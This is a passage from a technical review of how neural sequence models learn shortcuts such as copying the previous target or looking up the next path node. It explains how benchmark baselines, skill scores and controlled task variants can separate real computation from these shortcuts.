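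A reservoir that explains 86% of the variance therefore predicts far better than persistence, but it may be doing only what a delay line with a linear readout can do. A reservoir with an error well below 0.38 must be combining its inputs nonlinearly. The comparison is fair only if the delay line includes the input from nine steps back and both systems have access to the same earlier targets.

### Correct cells and correct rollouts

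Discrete simulations have a similar problem with high scores, though copying is not always the cause. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested whether neural networks can work out a cellular automaton's rule by watching it. Each grid has 8 × 8 black or white cells, and its edges wrap around. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. This gives 18 possible situations, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 262,144 possible rules.

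A model receives eight frames produced by a rule not used in training and must generate the next eight. The *rollout* counts as correct only if all 512 predicted cells are right. Guo and Liu kept only test grids whose first eight frames show every situation the model will need.

| Model | Cells right, one step ahead | Rollouts right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor that ignores the evidence | about 66–67% | 4.1% |
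| Standard convolutional network | 96.3% | 18.9% |
| LifeGPT design, average of three runs | 99.8% | 64.2% |

Several of the transformers became the predictor in the first row when training got stuck. This predictor doesn't use what the earlier frames reveal about the rule, yet it completes 4.1% of rollouts. Some continuations can therefore be predicted correctly without working out the rule, so the convolutional network's 18.9% should be compared with 4.1% instead of zero.

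The models received the true previous frame when Guo and Liu measured cell accuracy, and their own predictions during rollouts. The gap between 96.3% cell accuracy and 18.9% exact match comes from requiring every cell to be right, not from errors that build up during rollouts, because exact match would be the same under teacher forcing, as shown earlier.

A model can predict nearly every cell correctly and still have part of the rule wrong. The two rarest situations each make up about 0.2% of cells, so a model that gets only one of them wrong still predicts about 99.8% of cells correctly. A rollout has 512 cells. If the rare situation occurred independently in each cell, it would appear at least once in about 64% of rollouts, and the model would get those rollouts wrong. In two training runs of the LifeGPT design, a small difference in cell accuracy accompanied a large difference in rollout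 accuracy. One run got 99.99% of cells and 95% of rollouts right, and the other got 99.82% of cells and 51% of rollouts right.

The convolutional network must also handle some grids perfectly and make many mistakes on others, because if its errors were independent, it would almost never complete a rollout at 96.3% accuracy.

None of this shows that the network copies the previous frame. Averaged over all possible rules, a cell in a random starting grid is as likely to change as to stay the same, so copying would get about half the cells right at the first update. Copying could score higher on later frames, because some rules soon produce a still pattern. Measuring how much higher would require scoring a copied frame on the same test grids, as was possible for the grid answers in Grid-Bench. Without that score, 96.3% could mean that the network has learned most of each rule, or that it does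 well on grids that have stopped changing and poorly on the rest.

A small transformer can solve the task. When Guo and Liu gave the model each cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame as an additional input, its share of correct rollouts rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. The original transformer had access to the same frames but had not reliably learned to connect a neighbourhood in one frame with its outcome in the next.

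## Why do trained models settle on shortcuts?

Training reduces the mean loss over all scored positions, where the loss at each position is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct target. A rule that is right at most positions therefore removes most of the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the intended computation.

In the running-total task with 80% zeros, under teacher forcing, a model that gives every digit a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. If it learns to give 80% to the previous total and split the rest evenly among the other nine digits, the loss falls to 0.94. If it then learns that the total stays the same only when the input is 0, it can give the previous total 100% at those positions and split the probability evenly among the other nine digits elsewhere. This lowers the loss to 0.2 × ln 9, or 0.44, which is 81%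 below the original loss, without the model doing any addition.

All of the remaining loss comes from update positions. Training corrects the model at each position based on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so hold positions now contribute almost nothing to the total correction. A smaller total need not stop training, because common optimisers rescale small corrections. It matters more whether the model can learn the missing step from the update positions.

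A model should be able to learn the additions in the running-total task. Every update shows one addition with both numbers in view, and there are only 90 combinations of a previous total and a nonzero input. A training set of 100 sequences of 128 positions contains about 2,560 updates, or about 28 examples of each combination. If only one input in 1,000 were nonzero, a set of the same size would contain about 13 updates, and most of the combinations would never appear.

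### A path with one hard step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which the positions left over are much harder to learn from. The *path-star* task uses a graph with several arms that all begin at one start node. The model receives the connections between nodes in random order, along with the start node and the end node of one arm, and must write out the path from start to end.

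Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives an example with 12 arms and five nodes per path, counting the start. The start is node 29, the end is node 2 and the correct path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Under teacher forcing, a model can find most of these nodes easily:

| Target | 29 | 12 | 6 | 59 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy way to find it | Stated in the question | None | Follow the link from 12 | Follow the link from 6 | Follow the link from 59 |
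| Accuracy | 100% | 8.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shortcut is to look up the previous node and follow the only link that leads onwards from it. Copying the previous node would always be wrong here, since no node occurs twice on a path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

A model that guesses the first branch and looks up the rest gets 81.7% of tokens right under teacher forcing ((4 + 1/12)/5), but only 8.3% of whole paths (1/12). In free running, a wrong guess leads it down the wrong arm, and its token accuracy falls to 26.7%. If the nodes are labeled from 0 to 99, the lookup and the guess together reduce the average loss from 4.61 to 0.50.

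The one remaining target requires a search. The simplest method is to start at the end node, 2, and work backwards to 59, then 6, then 12. If the model still needed this method to predict the later nodes, those predictions would help it learn the method, since finding 59 takes one backward step and finding 6 takes two. Once the model looks up each later node from the previous one instead, it can learn the whole backward chain only from predicting the first branch.

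Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this makes learning close to a blind search. If one step of the chain is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too, so a partly correct method does not reduce the loss. With 10 candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only the right one helps. Their proof that the difficulty grows exponentially depends on assumptions about how the model searches, so it explains why learning is hard but does not prove that a real network must fail.

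Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments fit this account. They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models completed about 1/*d* of the paths, where *d* is the number of arms. The models had memorised the first branch for each training graph and could only guess it for new ones. When given a randomly chosen first branch, they followed it to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

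Reversing the targets, so that the model wrote the path from end to start, made the task easy even for models trained from scratch, because each node then follows from the one before it. Replacing the earlier targets with an uninformative symbol also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could no longer fit even the training data.

### What different supervision restored

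If the lookup rule hindered learning by dominating the loss, training on the first branch alone should help. Frydenlund (2024), in *On the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, tried this with two to five arms, using 11 training runs for each number of arms. None of the 44 runs learned the task. This rules out the simplest version of the loss-averaging argument, in which easy targets only outweigh the hard one in the loss. It leaves open the other version, in which the model needs easier targets of the same kind to learn the hard one.

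In one variant from the same experiments, the question came before the graph and the links of each arm stayed together in order. Every run solved this variant. Frydenlund later pointed out that this layout has its own shortcut, because the first branch is always a fixed number of positions before the end node. A model could solve it by copying from that distance, without following any links.

The 2025 experiments avoided that layout and changed the supervision in several ways. Each model was a small transformer trained on 100 million freshly generated examples. The table shows the percentage of runs (usually five per setting) that got more than 95% of paths right on graphs with three arms. A dash marks lengths that Frydenlund did not report.

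| Training method | 5 nodes | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 12 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Links of each arm in order, mixed with other arms | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Some earlier targets hidden at random | 100 | 80 | 0 | – |
| Extra loss for ranking all the later nodes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hiding earlier targets sometimes forces the model to find a node without its neighbour. The ranking loss makes it predict the whole rest of the path at every position, including the first. Both methods restore the need for the shorter searches, which the lookup rule had removed. Neither works at every size. With 15 nodes and three arms, no run reached 95%, even with the ranking loss.

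Another change left the lookup rule fully available, but training questions named a random node on the path instead of always naming the last one. Some questions then required one backward step and others two or three, and models learned the task on small graphs. Frydenlund concludes that training does not have to prevent the shortcut if it also includes easier versions of the hard step. Researchers do not yet know why the full search is so hard to learn from a single target.

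His results also suggest that choosing an arm is not the main difficulty. In some runs, the model had to start by listing every first branch with the end of its arm. It could identify the first branches and sort them numerically, but it usually failed to match a branch to the end of its arm, which requires no choice.

The outcome depends on details that have little to do with search. Naming a random node succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed training set, 100 possible labels and the question after the graph, as in the original setup. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) likewise attributes differences between published path-star scores to whether models trained on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs or on new graphs in every batch.

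In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With standard training, accuracy stayed at 50% at every training set size. Models that also had to predict one token further ahead reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the extra token helped only by blocking the lookup rule. They replaced the star with a tree that branches at every node, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Standard training now improved with more data and larger models, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. Their analysis of a two-layer transformer suggests that the extra prediction trains the first layer directly to find the end node, and the second layer can then look up the node before it. In standard training, each layer has to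 learn its part while the other is still wrong.

### Copying from a fixed distance

Even when copying is the right method, a model can learn a version of it that works only on the training data. One researcher trained three very small transformers on 24-letter strings, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. After the first block, every letter matches the one six positions earlier.

One model had a single layer and was modified so that each position also carried information about the previous letter. It learned shifted copy with a lag of six. An unmodified one-layer model learned a looser rule that favoured letters from roughly the last ten positions. A two-layer model seemed to search for an earlier occurrence of the current letter and copy the letter that followed it. All three also learned not to predict the same letter twice in a row.

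That last rule causes few errors on average, because two neighbouring letters in a random block match only one time in 26. But on blocks such as AABBCC, it is wrong half the time. The modified one-layer model's loss rose from 1.24 on ordinary strings to 2.31 on these, and the two-layer model's loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31.

The two models differed on strings that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF. The one-layer model favoured another ABCDEF, consistent with a fixed lag of six, while the two-layer model strongly predicted XYZRST again. Either answer is acceptable because the training data don't determine how such a string should continue. But a fixed lag of six would fail on a repeating block of five letters, where it would predict the letter just read. Every block in training had six letters, so learning a more general rule would not have reduced the one-layer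 model's training loss.

### Loss on the answer alone

In 2026, another researcher compared training on every position with training on the final answer only. The task was to combine up to six symmetries of a triangle (rotations and reflections) in order. A model can do this step by step with a 36-entry table, or memorise the result of each of the 46,656 possible sequences of six.

Standard transformers always memorised when the loss covered every position, but when it covered only the answer, they sometimes learned to work through at least part of the sequence step by step, depending on the random starting weights. Models that reuse one layer several times usually learned the stepwise method. Once a model had learned it, further training with the loss on every position did not remove it.

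Training on the answer first and training on every position from the start both gave almost perfect accuracy, so the researcher had to look inside the models to tell them apart. In a model trained on the answer first, the intermediate results appeared in successive layers, and deleting them ruined the answer. In a model trained on every position from the start, the intermediate results were never detectable clearly above chance, and the final answer appeared by the third layer, too early for six separate steps.

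The symbols at the other positions were either random or fixed markers, so predicting them taught the model nothing about combining symmetries. The researcher suggests that leaving those positions out of the loss let the model use them to store intermediate results. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small number of runs.

Scoring only the answer helped here but failed on the path-star task. One likely reason is that this training set also contained shorter sequences, so the model could learn to combine two symmetries before it had to combine six. Frydenlund's runs on the first branch alone had no easier cases.

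### When copying is a passing stage

During training, a model usually stops relying on copying alone if the exceptions are common enough and it can learn to handle them with a small addition to what it already does. *Copying Before Suppression* follows this process in Pythia language models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. It tests them on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be Mary. A model that copies the repeated name answers John.

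The models first chose between the two names at about chance, then got worse. The smallest model's accuracy fell to 31.7% after 2,000 training steps before recovering to nearly perfect. Its average loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so the loss curve did not show the problem. The same dip occurred in all nine further runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, with an average low point of 27.7%.

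The researchers traced the dip to a set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the new name, which shows that the heads were copying it. Another head, which lowers the score of the repeated name in the finished model, was almost inactive at the low point. It directed under 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name, but 1,000 training steps later it directed 85% there.

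Transplanting the finished version of that one head into the early model raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. The early model therefore already had much of what it needed and mainly lacked a way to suppress the copied name. The experiments do not explain why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once the model has started copying, or the order may come from the training text.

Guan and Huang (2023) found a broader form of the same learning order in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages of text. Early in training, about 90% of the model's predictions were tokens that had already occurred in the passage. It was slower to learn to predict new tokens.

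Whether a model leaves this stage can depend on when training stops. In Guan and Huang's run, the loss on held-out text began to rise at step 1,500, when the model still repeated far more than real text does. Researchers often stop at that point to avoid overfitting, but doing so here would have preserved the bias toward repetition. Training longer reduced the bias, but the text the model generated then fitted its prompts poorly. The small training set makes this conflict sharper than in ordinary pretraining.

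### When training stays with copying

A model may also keep copying because the steps where copying is wrong add almost nothing to the training loss, even though the model's usefulness depends on them. This happens in imitation learning, where a model learns to control a vehicle or robot by predicting an expert's actions. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. Repeating the previous action is right at all steps but one, but a car that follows this rule never starts moving.

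Wen and colleagues expect such "copycat" behaviour when an expert's actions change slowly and the model can recover the previous action from its input. They tested this on six simulated control tasks by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On a walking humanoid, the network's squared error was 0.018 for the imitator's actions and 0.693 for the expert's. The more predictable an imitator's actions were, the worse it tended to perform.

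Held-out expert data does not reveal the fault because, as in teacher forcing, the previous action in those recordings is the expert's own. Wen and colleagues note that giving imitators a longer history often improves their predictions on such data but worsens their actual control.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, found the same failure in a simulated drone trained on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. Its typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Lee then swapped individual inputs between frames. Replacing the last command changed the drone's output by 0.85 metres per second, whereas replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01.

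Removing the last command from the input did not solve the problem, because the model then copied the measured velocity, which is nearly equal to the last command. The model first succeeded after it flew the drone and an expert planner labeled the situations it got into. After one round of this, it completed 21.1% of 180 missions. The new data included the results of the model's own mistakes, which the expert recordings lacked.

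Further rounds did not improve on that score, and the models still copied the last command on expert frames. One version gave extra weight to the moments when the action changes, which is the most direct way to address the averaging problem. It did no better than the first round, but Lee trained only one model per version, so this is weak evidence against reweighting in general.

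## Which baselines should a benchmark report, and how?

Copying can score well without the intended computation, but on some benchmarks other simple rules do much better. Lžičař's *CELLARC* (2025) tests whether a model can work out the rule of a cellular automaton from examples. Each automaton is a row of cells in two to six colours. The model is given five rows and what each one turns into, then has to predict what a sixth row becomes. The table gives the percentage of cells that different methods got right on an ordinary test set and on a harder one with more chaotic automata.

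| Method | Ordinary set | Harder set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random colour | 29.7 | 17.6 |
| Copy of the input row | 32.7 | 18.0 |
| Most frequent colour in the episode | 50.4 | 28.2 |
| Local map | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| LSTM | 51.0 | 27.9 |
| Best trained network (a transformer) | 58.0 | 32.4 |

The local map records which colour followed each pattern of neighbouring cells in the five examples and uses the most common colour for patterns that did not occur.

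On the ordinary set, only two of the 12 large networks that Lžičař trained scored more than one point above the rule that paints every cell the most frequent colour. Eight were above it by less than a point, and two were below it. If copying were the only baseline, all 12 would look successful, because copying barely beats a random choice here. The eight networks may not have learned the most-frequent-colour rule, but their averages are little evidence that they learned anything better.

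### Six baselines

A benchmark therefore needs several baselines, each of which detects a different weakness in the data.

| Baseline | How it predicts | What a high score reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent target | Always gives the commonest target | Some targets are much more common than others |
| Shifted copy at the best lag | Repeats the target from *k* positions earlier | Targets persist or recur in a cycle |
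| Initial-state copy | Returns the starting state | Most of the state ends up unchanged |
| Short-window (n-gram) predictor | Looks up the last few symbols in a table of counts | The answer depends on nearby symbols only |
| Order-ignoring predictor | Sees which symbols occurred but not in what order | The order of operations hardly matters |
| Classifier on summary features | Sees only totals, such as the item's length | The generator leaves traces of the answer in an item's size or make-up |

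On the running total with 80% zeros, always answering 0 is the same rule as copying the initial state, because the total starts at 0.

A short-window predictor given the previous total and the current input scores 100%, because it only needs a table of 100 additions. Adding the two is the intended computation, not a shortcut, but the perfect score shows that the task under teacher forcing doesn't test memory over more than one step. A predictor given only the last three inputs and no totals can score at most 14.6%, which it gets by adding them up.

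The order-ignoring predictor can also reach 100% on the running total, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This task therefore can't show whether a model is sensitive to order. Order matters for the triangle symmetries, but the number of reflections alone determines whether the result is a rotation or a reflection. That leaves three candidates out of six, so a predictor that ignores order can get at least a third of the answers right, twice the chance level.

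### An n-gram model that passed a test of syntax

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, tested whether LSTM language models represent sentence structure. They gave each model a little extra training on 20 sentences of one type and measured how much better it then predicted new sentences. One type contained phrases like "the cake that the baker baked", and another had phrases like "the baker that baked the cake". The models improved more on new sentences of the same type than on other types, which the researchers took as a sign that the models represent syntax.

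Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, ran the same test with two baselines that could not have learned syntax from the extra sentences. One was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three words before it. For six of the seven sentence types, it improved more on sentences of the same type. A word pair such as "that the" could be enough to produce this result, because it occurs in the first phrase above but not the second.

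For the other baseline, Kodner and Gupta used the original LSTMs but scrambled the words of every extra sentence, which removed the syntax and kept the vocabulary. For six of the seven types, these models also improved more on sentences of the same type than on sentences of other types.

Both baselines showed smaller effects than the original models, so the replication doesn't prove that the LSTMs lacked syntax, but it does show that a model could pass the test with any difference in the right direction, however small. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and vocabulary together explain the larger effect, since the n-gram model and the scrambled version each did well on some comparisons where the other failed. They did not test a baseline that combines word order and vocabulary.

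### Classifiers on summary features

The overall size or make-up of generated items can also reveal their answers. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in a test based on Petri nets. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them, and a transition can fire only when its input places hold enough tokens. The questions include whether a net can reach a state where nothing can fire (a deadlock) and how many different states it can reach in a given number of steps. If nets with deadlocks tended to have fewer connections, a model could do well by counting connections.

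Koussios and colleagues trained a separate linear model for each type of question. Its features were counts of places, transitions, connections and tokens, plus the numbers stated in the question for numerical questions. They measured accuracy on questions left out of training and compared it with a trivial baseline for the same question type.

| Question | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
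| Can the net reach a deadlock? | −4.83 |
| Do token counts stay within a limit? | −3.83 |
| Is a given transition unable ever to fire? | +4.00 |
| Can a given transition always fire again later? | +2.50 |
| How many states can the net reach? | +0.08 |
| How few steps does a target need? | +1.08 |

The negative figures mean that patterns in the training questions did not hold for the other questions. Even the four-point gain could be due to chance. There are 600 questions of each yes-or-no type across the three difficulty levels, so if the classifier used all of them, the standard error is about two points.

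The most-frequent baseline is also useful here. Half of the yes-or-no answers are "yes", so always giving the same answer scores 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna matched this baseline on the hard questions about token limits, scoring exactly 50.0% at all three levels of reasoning effort.

Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), in *TRACTA*, did find a clue of this kind. They generated 200 sequences of events, such as cyber attacks and supply delays, and asked models whether the events in each sequence add up to a lasting breakdown. The score is macro-F1, which averages performance over the two answers and is 1 for a perfect model. A simple classifier reached 0.899 when given the names of targets and locations, because the same names recur across sequences. Romei de Socio and colleagues then replaced the names with aliases that are consistent only within one sequence, which lowered the classifier's score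 to 0.562.

However, a classifier that saw only summaries of how often these aliases recurred still scored 0.732, compared with 0.693 for a transformer trained on the events themselves and 0.787 for the best system. The test set has only 30 sequences, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. Romei de Socio and colleagues also point out that the diagnostic doesn't show which features the main models use. But it is a much more demanding baseline for the best system than guessing.

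### Fitting and scoring the baselines

Any baseline that has something to learn should learn it from the training data. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the standard procedure for baselines that see only part of the input. A researcher reduces the training and test items to the chosen part, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set and scores it on the reduced test set.

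Fitting on the test items instead can produce absurdly high scores. Suppose a short-window predictor uses the last four digits to predict the next one in a string of 1,000 random digits. There are 10,000 possible windows, so most of those in the string occur only once, and a table built from the string just records the digit that followed each. It would get about 95% right on the same string and 10% on a new one. Choosing the best lag on test data causes a smaller error of the same kind, as explained earlier.

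The baseline should also have access to the same examples as the model. In CELLARC, the most-common-colour baseline uses the most common colour in the current episode, which a model can also observe. A baseline that used the most common colour in the whole training set would ignore the episode's own colours and might make the networks look better than they are.

A benchmark also has to score the model and the baseline on the same test items. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, makes this part of the definition of a skill score. In Grid-Bench, Xu and colleagues therefore calculated a separate baseline for each model, using only the instances that model answered. After 64 events, a grid of zeros was correct on 48.8% of cells for GPT-5.6 Sol's instances, almost eight percentage points less than for Claude 5 Sonnet's.

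CELLARC shows how much the choice of items can affect a comparison. To save money, Lžičař tested GPT-5 on only 100 episodes from each test set. On the ordinary set, GPT-5 got 62.3% of the cells right, while the best transformer got 61.2% on the same 100 episodes and 58.0% on all 1,000. Using the transformer's full-set score therefore raises GPT-5's lead from 1.1 points to 4.3. On the harder set, it lowers the lead from 20.0 points to 15.7. The main results table gives the copying and most-frequent baselines only for the full sets, so GPT-5's margin over them is uncertain.

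### Reading a score against a baseline

A *skill score* is the share of the gap between a baseline and perfect accuracy that a model closes:

skill = (*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*)

where *A* is the model's accuracy and *B* is the baseline's. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

A skill score depends on the baseline used. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of a year of rain forecasts that were correct on 304 of 365 days. Their skill is 0.61 compared with random forecasts that predict rain equally often. But 260 of the days were dry, so always predicting dry weather would be right 71% of the time, and the skill compared with that baseline is 0.42. The guide advises that random chance is usually not the best baseline and suggests persistence or the long-term average instead.

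Suppose a model scores 84% on the running total under teacher forcing and is right at every hold position. Hold positions make up 80% of all positions, so the other four points come from update positions. These make up the remaining 20%, so the model gets 4/20, or 20%, of them right. Its skill score against shifted copy is also (0.84 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.2.

The two figures agree only because the model makes no mistakes at hold positions. With *u* for the share of update positions, *U* for accuracy there and *H* for accuracy at hold positions, the overall accuracy is (1 − *u*)*H* + *uU*. The baseline is 1 − *u*, so

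skill = *U* − (1 − *H*)(1 − *u*)/*u*

On this task, (1 − *u*)/*u* is 4, so each percentage point of error at hold positions lowers the skill score by 0.04. The table compares two simple rules with four imaginary models.

| Predictor | Hold | Update | Overall | Skill against copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted copy | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| Copy, but guess a new digit at updates | 100% | 11.1% | 82.2% | 0.11 |
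| Model A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.20 |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 84% | 0.20 |
| Model C | 80% | 100% | 84% | 0.20 |
| Model D | 80% | 60% | 76% | −0.20 |

Models A, B and C have the same overall accuracy and skill score, but A rarely gets an addition right and C always does. C's only error is sometimes changing the total when the input is 0. Model D does worse than copying overall, although it gets 60% of the updates right and copying gets none.

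Rarer updates make the disagreement larger. If only 2% of positions are updates, a model that gets 49% of them right and 1% of hold positions wrong has a skill score of exactly 0. The score is also imprecise when updates are this rare, because a one-point change in overall accuracy moves it by 0.5.

Accuracy at update positions needs its own baseline. The second rule in the table is to pick one of the other nine digits at random whenever the input isn't 0, which gets 11.1% of updates right without any addition. Model A's 20% is only about nine points higher.

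The two measures gave conflicting results in Grid-Bench. After 64 events, MiniMax M2.5's skill score against a copy of the initial grid was only 0.03, because its mistakes on cells that should have kept their initial values cancelled almost all of its gain on the changed cells.

Reporting update positions alone would hide such mistakes. *StateCraft* (2026) evaluates models that generate video of a computer screen, where most pixels never change and can mask errors in the rest. One of its scores covers only the pixels that a command should change, and measures whether they are closer to the correct new appearance than to the old one. A model that copies the old screen scores zero. But this score alone wouldn't penalise a model for damaging the rest of the screen. *StateCraft* has other scores for the regions that show the state of the interface.

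If a benchmark has room for only one number besides overall accuracy, *H* + *U* − 1 is a reasonable choice. *Forecast verification* describes the equivalent for yes-or-no forecasts, which is the accuracy for events plus the accuracy for non-events, minus 1. Shifted copy scores 0 on *H* + *U* − 1, and the score doesn't depend on how common updates are. Models A to D would score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. But A's score could also come from a model that is right at 60% of both kinds of position, so reporting *H* and *U* separately is still better.

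Readers also need to know the highest attainable accuracy if it is below 100%. On the running total with hidden errors, the best predictor that sees the previous target and the current input has a skill score of only 0.79 against shifted copy, because a score of 1 requires 100% accuracy, which is unattainable on this task.

### What a weak baseline score rules out

A model may use a shortcut that a fixed list of baselines doesn't cover. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code letter to each sentence. For example, when the first sentence had an A, a B in the second meant "follows", an F meant "contradicts" and a D meant "neither". Each letter appeared equally often with all three answers, so a baseline that reads only one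 sentence could not use the code, but a model that reads both only has to memorise nine pairs of letters.

The effect was weaker in the original data. A classifier that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a human reader, raised this to 74.6%, cutting errors by 15%. The usual one-sentence baseline could not have revealed this improvement.

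Each baseline can put an upper bound on how well a stated class of rules performs, though no list of baselines can rule out every shortcut. If the best lag up to 64 scores 80%, no rule that copies from one fixed lag in that range does better on this data, apart from sampling error. A short-window predictor covers a wider class, including rules that combine several earlier targets. With enough training data, it approaches the best accuracy possible for any rule that sees only that window. Testing lags one at a time would miss the two-term recurrence that Dong found, but a table that includes both terms could detect it.

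These limits are only as reliable as the baseline. A four-digit window has 10,000 possible values, and 100 training sequences of 128 positions provide about one example of each, so the table may score low only because it had too little data. The classifier in PetriBench is linear, so it could miss an answer that depends on whether the number of connections is odd or even.

The local map in CELLARC may also be weaker than it should be. Lžičař reports in one place that about 50% of the patterns in the harder test set also appear in the examples, and in another that about 20% do. If the 50% figure is correct, a complete lookup table should get roughly half the cells right, apart from problems at the edges of a row, but the local map got 29.8%. This is possibly because the local map, as described, uses patterns wide enough for one step of the automaton, while some targets are two or three steps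 ahead.

Several weak rules can also score well in combination, as copying and "empty" did for the beakers. Benchmark designers can check for this by computing the share of test items that at least one baseline gets right. No rule that only switches between those baselines can score higher than this share. Lžičař reports a similar limit for CELLARC, where choosing the better of the transformer and the local map for each episode raises accuracy on the 100 ordinary episodes from 61.2% to 65.4%. The limit becomes useless if there are too many baselines. For the running total, ten baselines that each always answer with a different digit would together cover every target.

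A *high* baseline score also doesn't show that a model uses the shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) examined the same kind of sentence-pair task, natural language inference (NLI). The researchers edited the first sentence so that a model reading only the second would fail. Models trained on both sentences still got most of these items right, even though their training data contained the shortcut.

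## Which controls separate computation from copying?

The baselines in the previous section measure how well simple rules do on an existing dataset. A control changes the data so that copying and computing no longer give the same answers. The running total is a good first example because a designer can change one feature at a time and recalculate each rule's score.

### Changing the running total

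The first row of the table shows the original task, with 80% zeros and the true earlier totals visible. The next three rows each show the task with one change, and the last row shows it with two. All sequences have 16 positions and start from a known 0.

| Version | Copying | Another rule that never adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 82.2% (copy, but guess a new digit if the input isn't 0) |
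| All ten digits equally common | 10% | 20% (the same rule) |
| Input never 0 | 0% | 11.1% (guess any digit except the previous total) |
| Earlier totals withheld | 29.3% | 54.7% (repeat the last nonzero input) |
| Totals withheld, only the last position scored | 11.6% | 20.8% (repeat the last nonzero input) |

With uniform inputs, copying is at chance at every lag, but a model can still reach 20% by keeping the total when the input is 0 and guessing otherwise. Any rule that ignores even one of the inputs since the last visible total scores exactly 10%, because the missing digit is equally likely to be any value. Dong relies on the same property in the parity task, where the answer is independent of any incomplete set of the relevant bits. With uniform inputs, however, only one position in ten is a hold position, so the task hardly tests whether a model can keep a total through a long run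 of holds.

If the input is never 0, copying the previous total is always wrong, but a model that has learned only to avoid that total is right 11.1% of the time. The baseline is therefore 11.1% instead of 10%. The difference is small for ten digits, but with three symbols the same rule would score 50% instead of 33%. This version also has no hold positions, so a model that wrongly changes the total when the input is 0 could still get a perfect score.

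In a quiet stream, a model can still copy the inputs when the earlier totals are withheld. The total equals the first nonzero input until a second one arrives, so repeating the last nonzero input scores 54.7% without any addition. On sequences of 128 positions, the same method scores only 16.0%.

Scoring only the final state prevents easy early positions from raising the average. Shifted copy can still score well if the model can see the second-to-last total, since repeating that total is right 80% of the time. Scoring only the final state also makes the accuracy estimate less precise. A test of 100 sequences has only 100 scored answers, so if a model gets half of them right, its accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points.

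When inputs are uniform, totals are withheld and only the final state is scored, no rule that skips an input can exceed 10% accuracy. These controls don't test sensitivity to order, which requires an operation other than addition because a sum is the same in any order.

### Moving the earlier answer

Designers of benchmarks that have to show earlier answers can vary how far back those answers are. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the architecture of that name, explains that if the distance from each symbol to its copy never changes, a model can copy by applying a fixed delay, without looking at what the symbols are. The Selective Copying task puts random gaps between the symbols, so a model has to decide from their content which ones to keep.

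A model can also use constant filler to keep track of time. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) tested this on a copying task whose delay contains only zeros. A GRU, an older recurrent network, scored 27.81% with the zeros and about 10% when random noise replaced them at test time. The paper's own design, which leaves its memory unchanged at many steps, fell from 85.31% to 48.56%. Noise could also damage the stored symbols directly, so timing may not explain all of the loss.

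With random gaps, a model can still use another easy rule, which is to keep every symbol that isn't filler. *KOSS* (2025) points out that Mamba can solve Selective Copying this way, and adds distractors that look like the symbols to copy. At the hardest setting, with 50% interference, Mamba scored 13.5% and the paper's own model scored 79.2%.

The running total has a similar problem. If a designer shows the true total only occasionally, after one to eight inputs with each gap equally likely, a rule that copies from a fixed distance will often have no total to copy. But a model that copies the last total shown is right 44.1% of the time when 80% of inputs are zero, compared with only 10% when inputs are uniform.

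### Items on which the rules disagree

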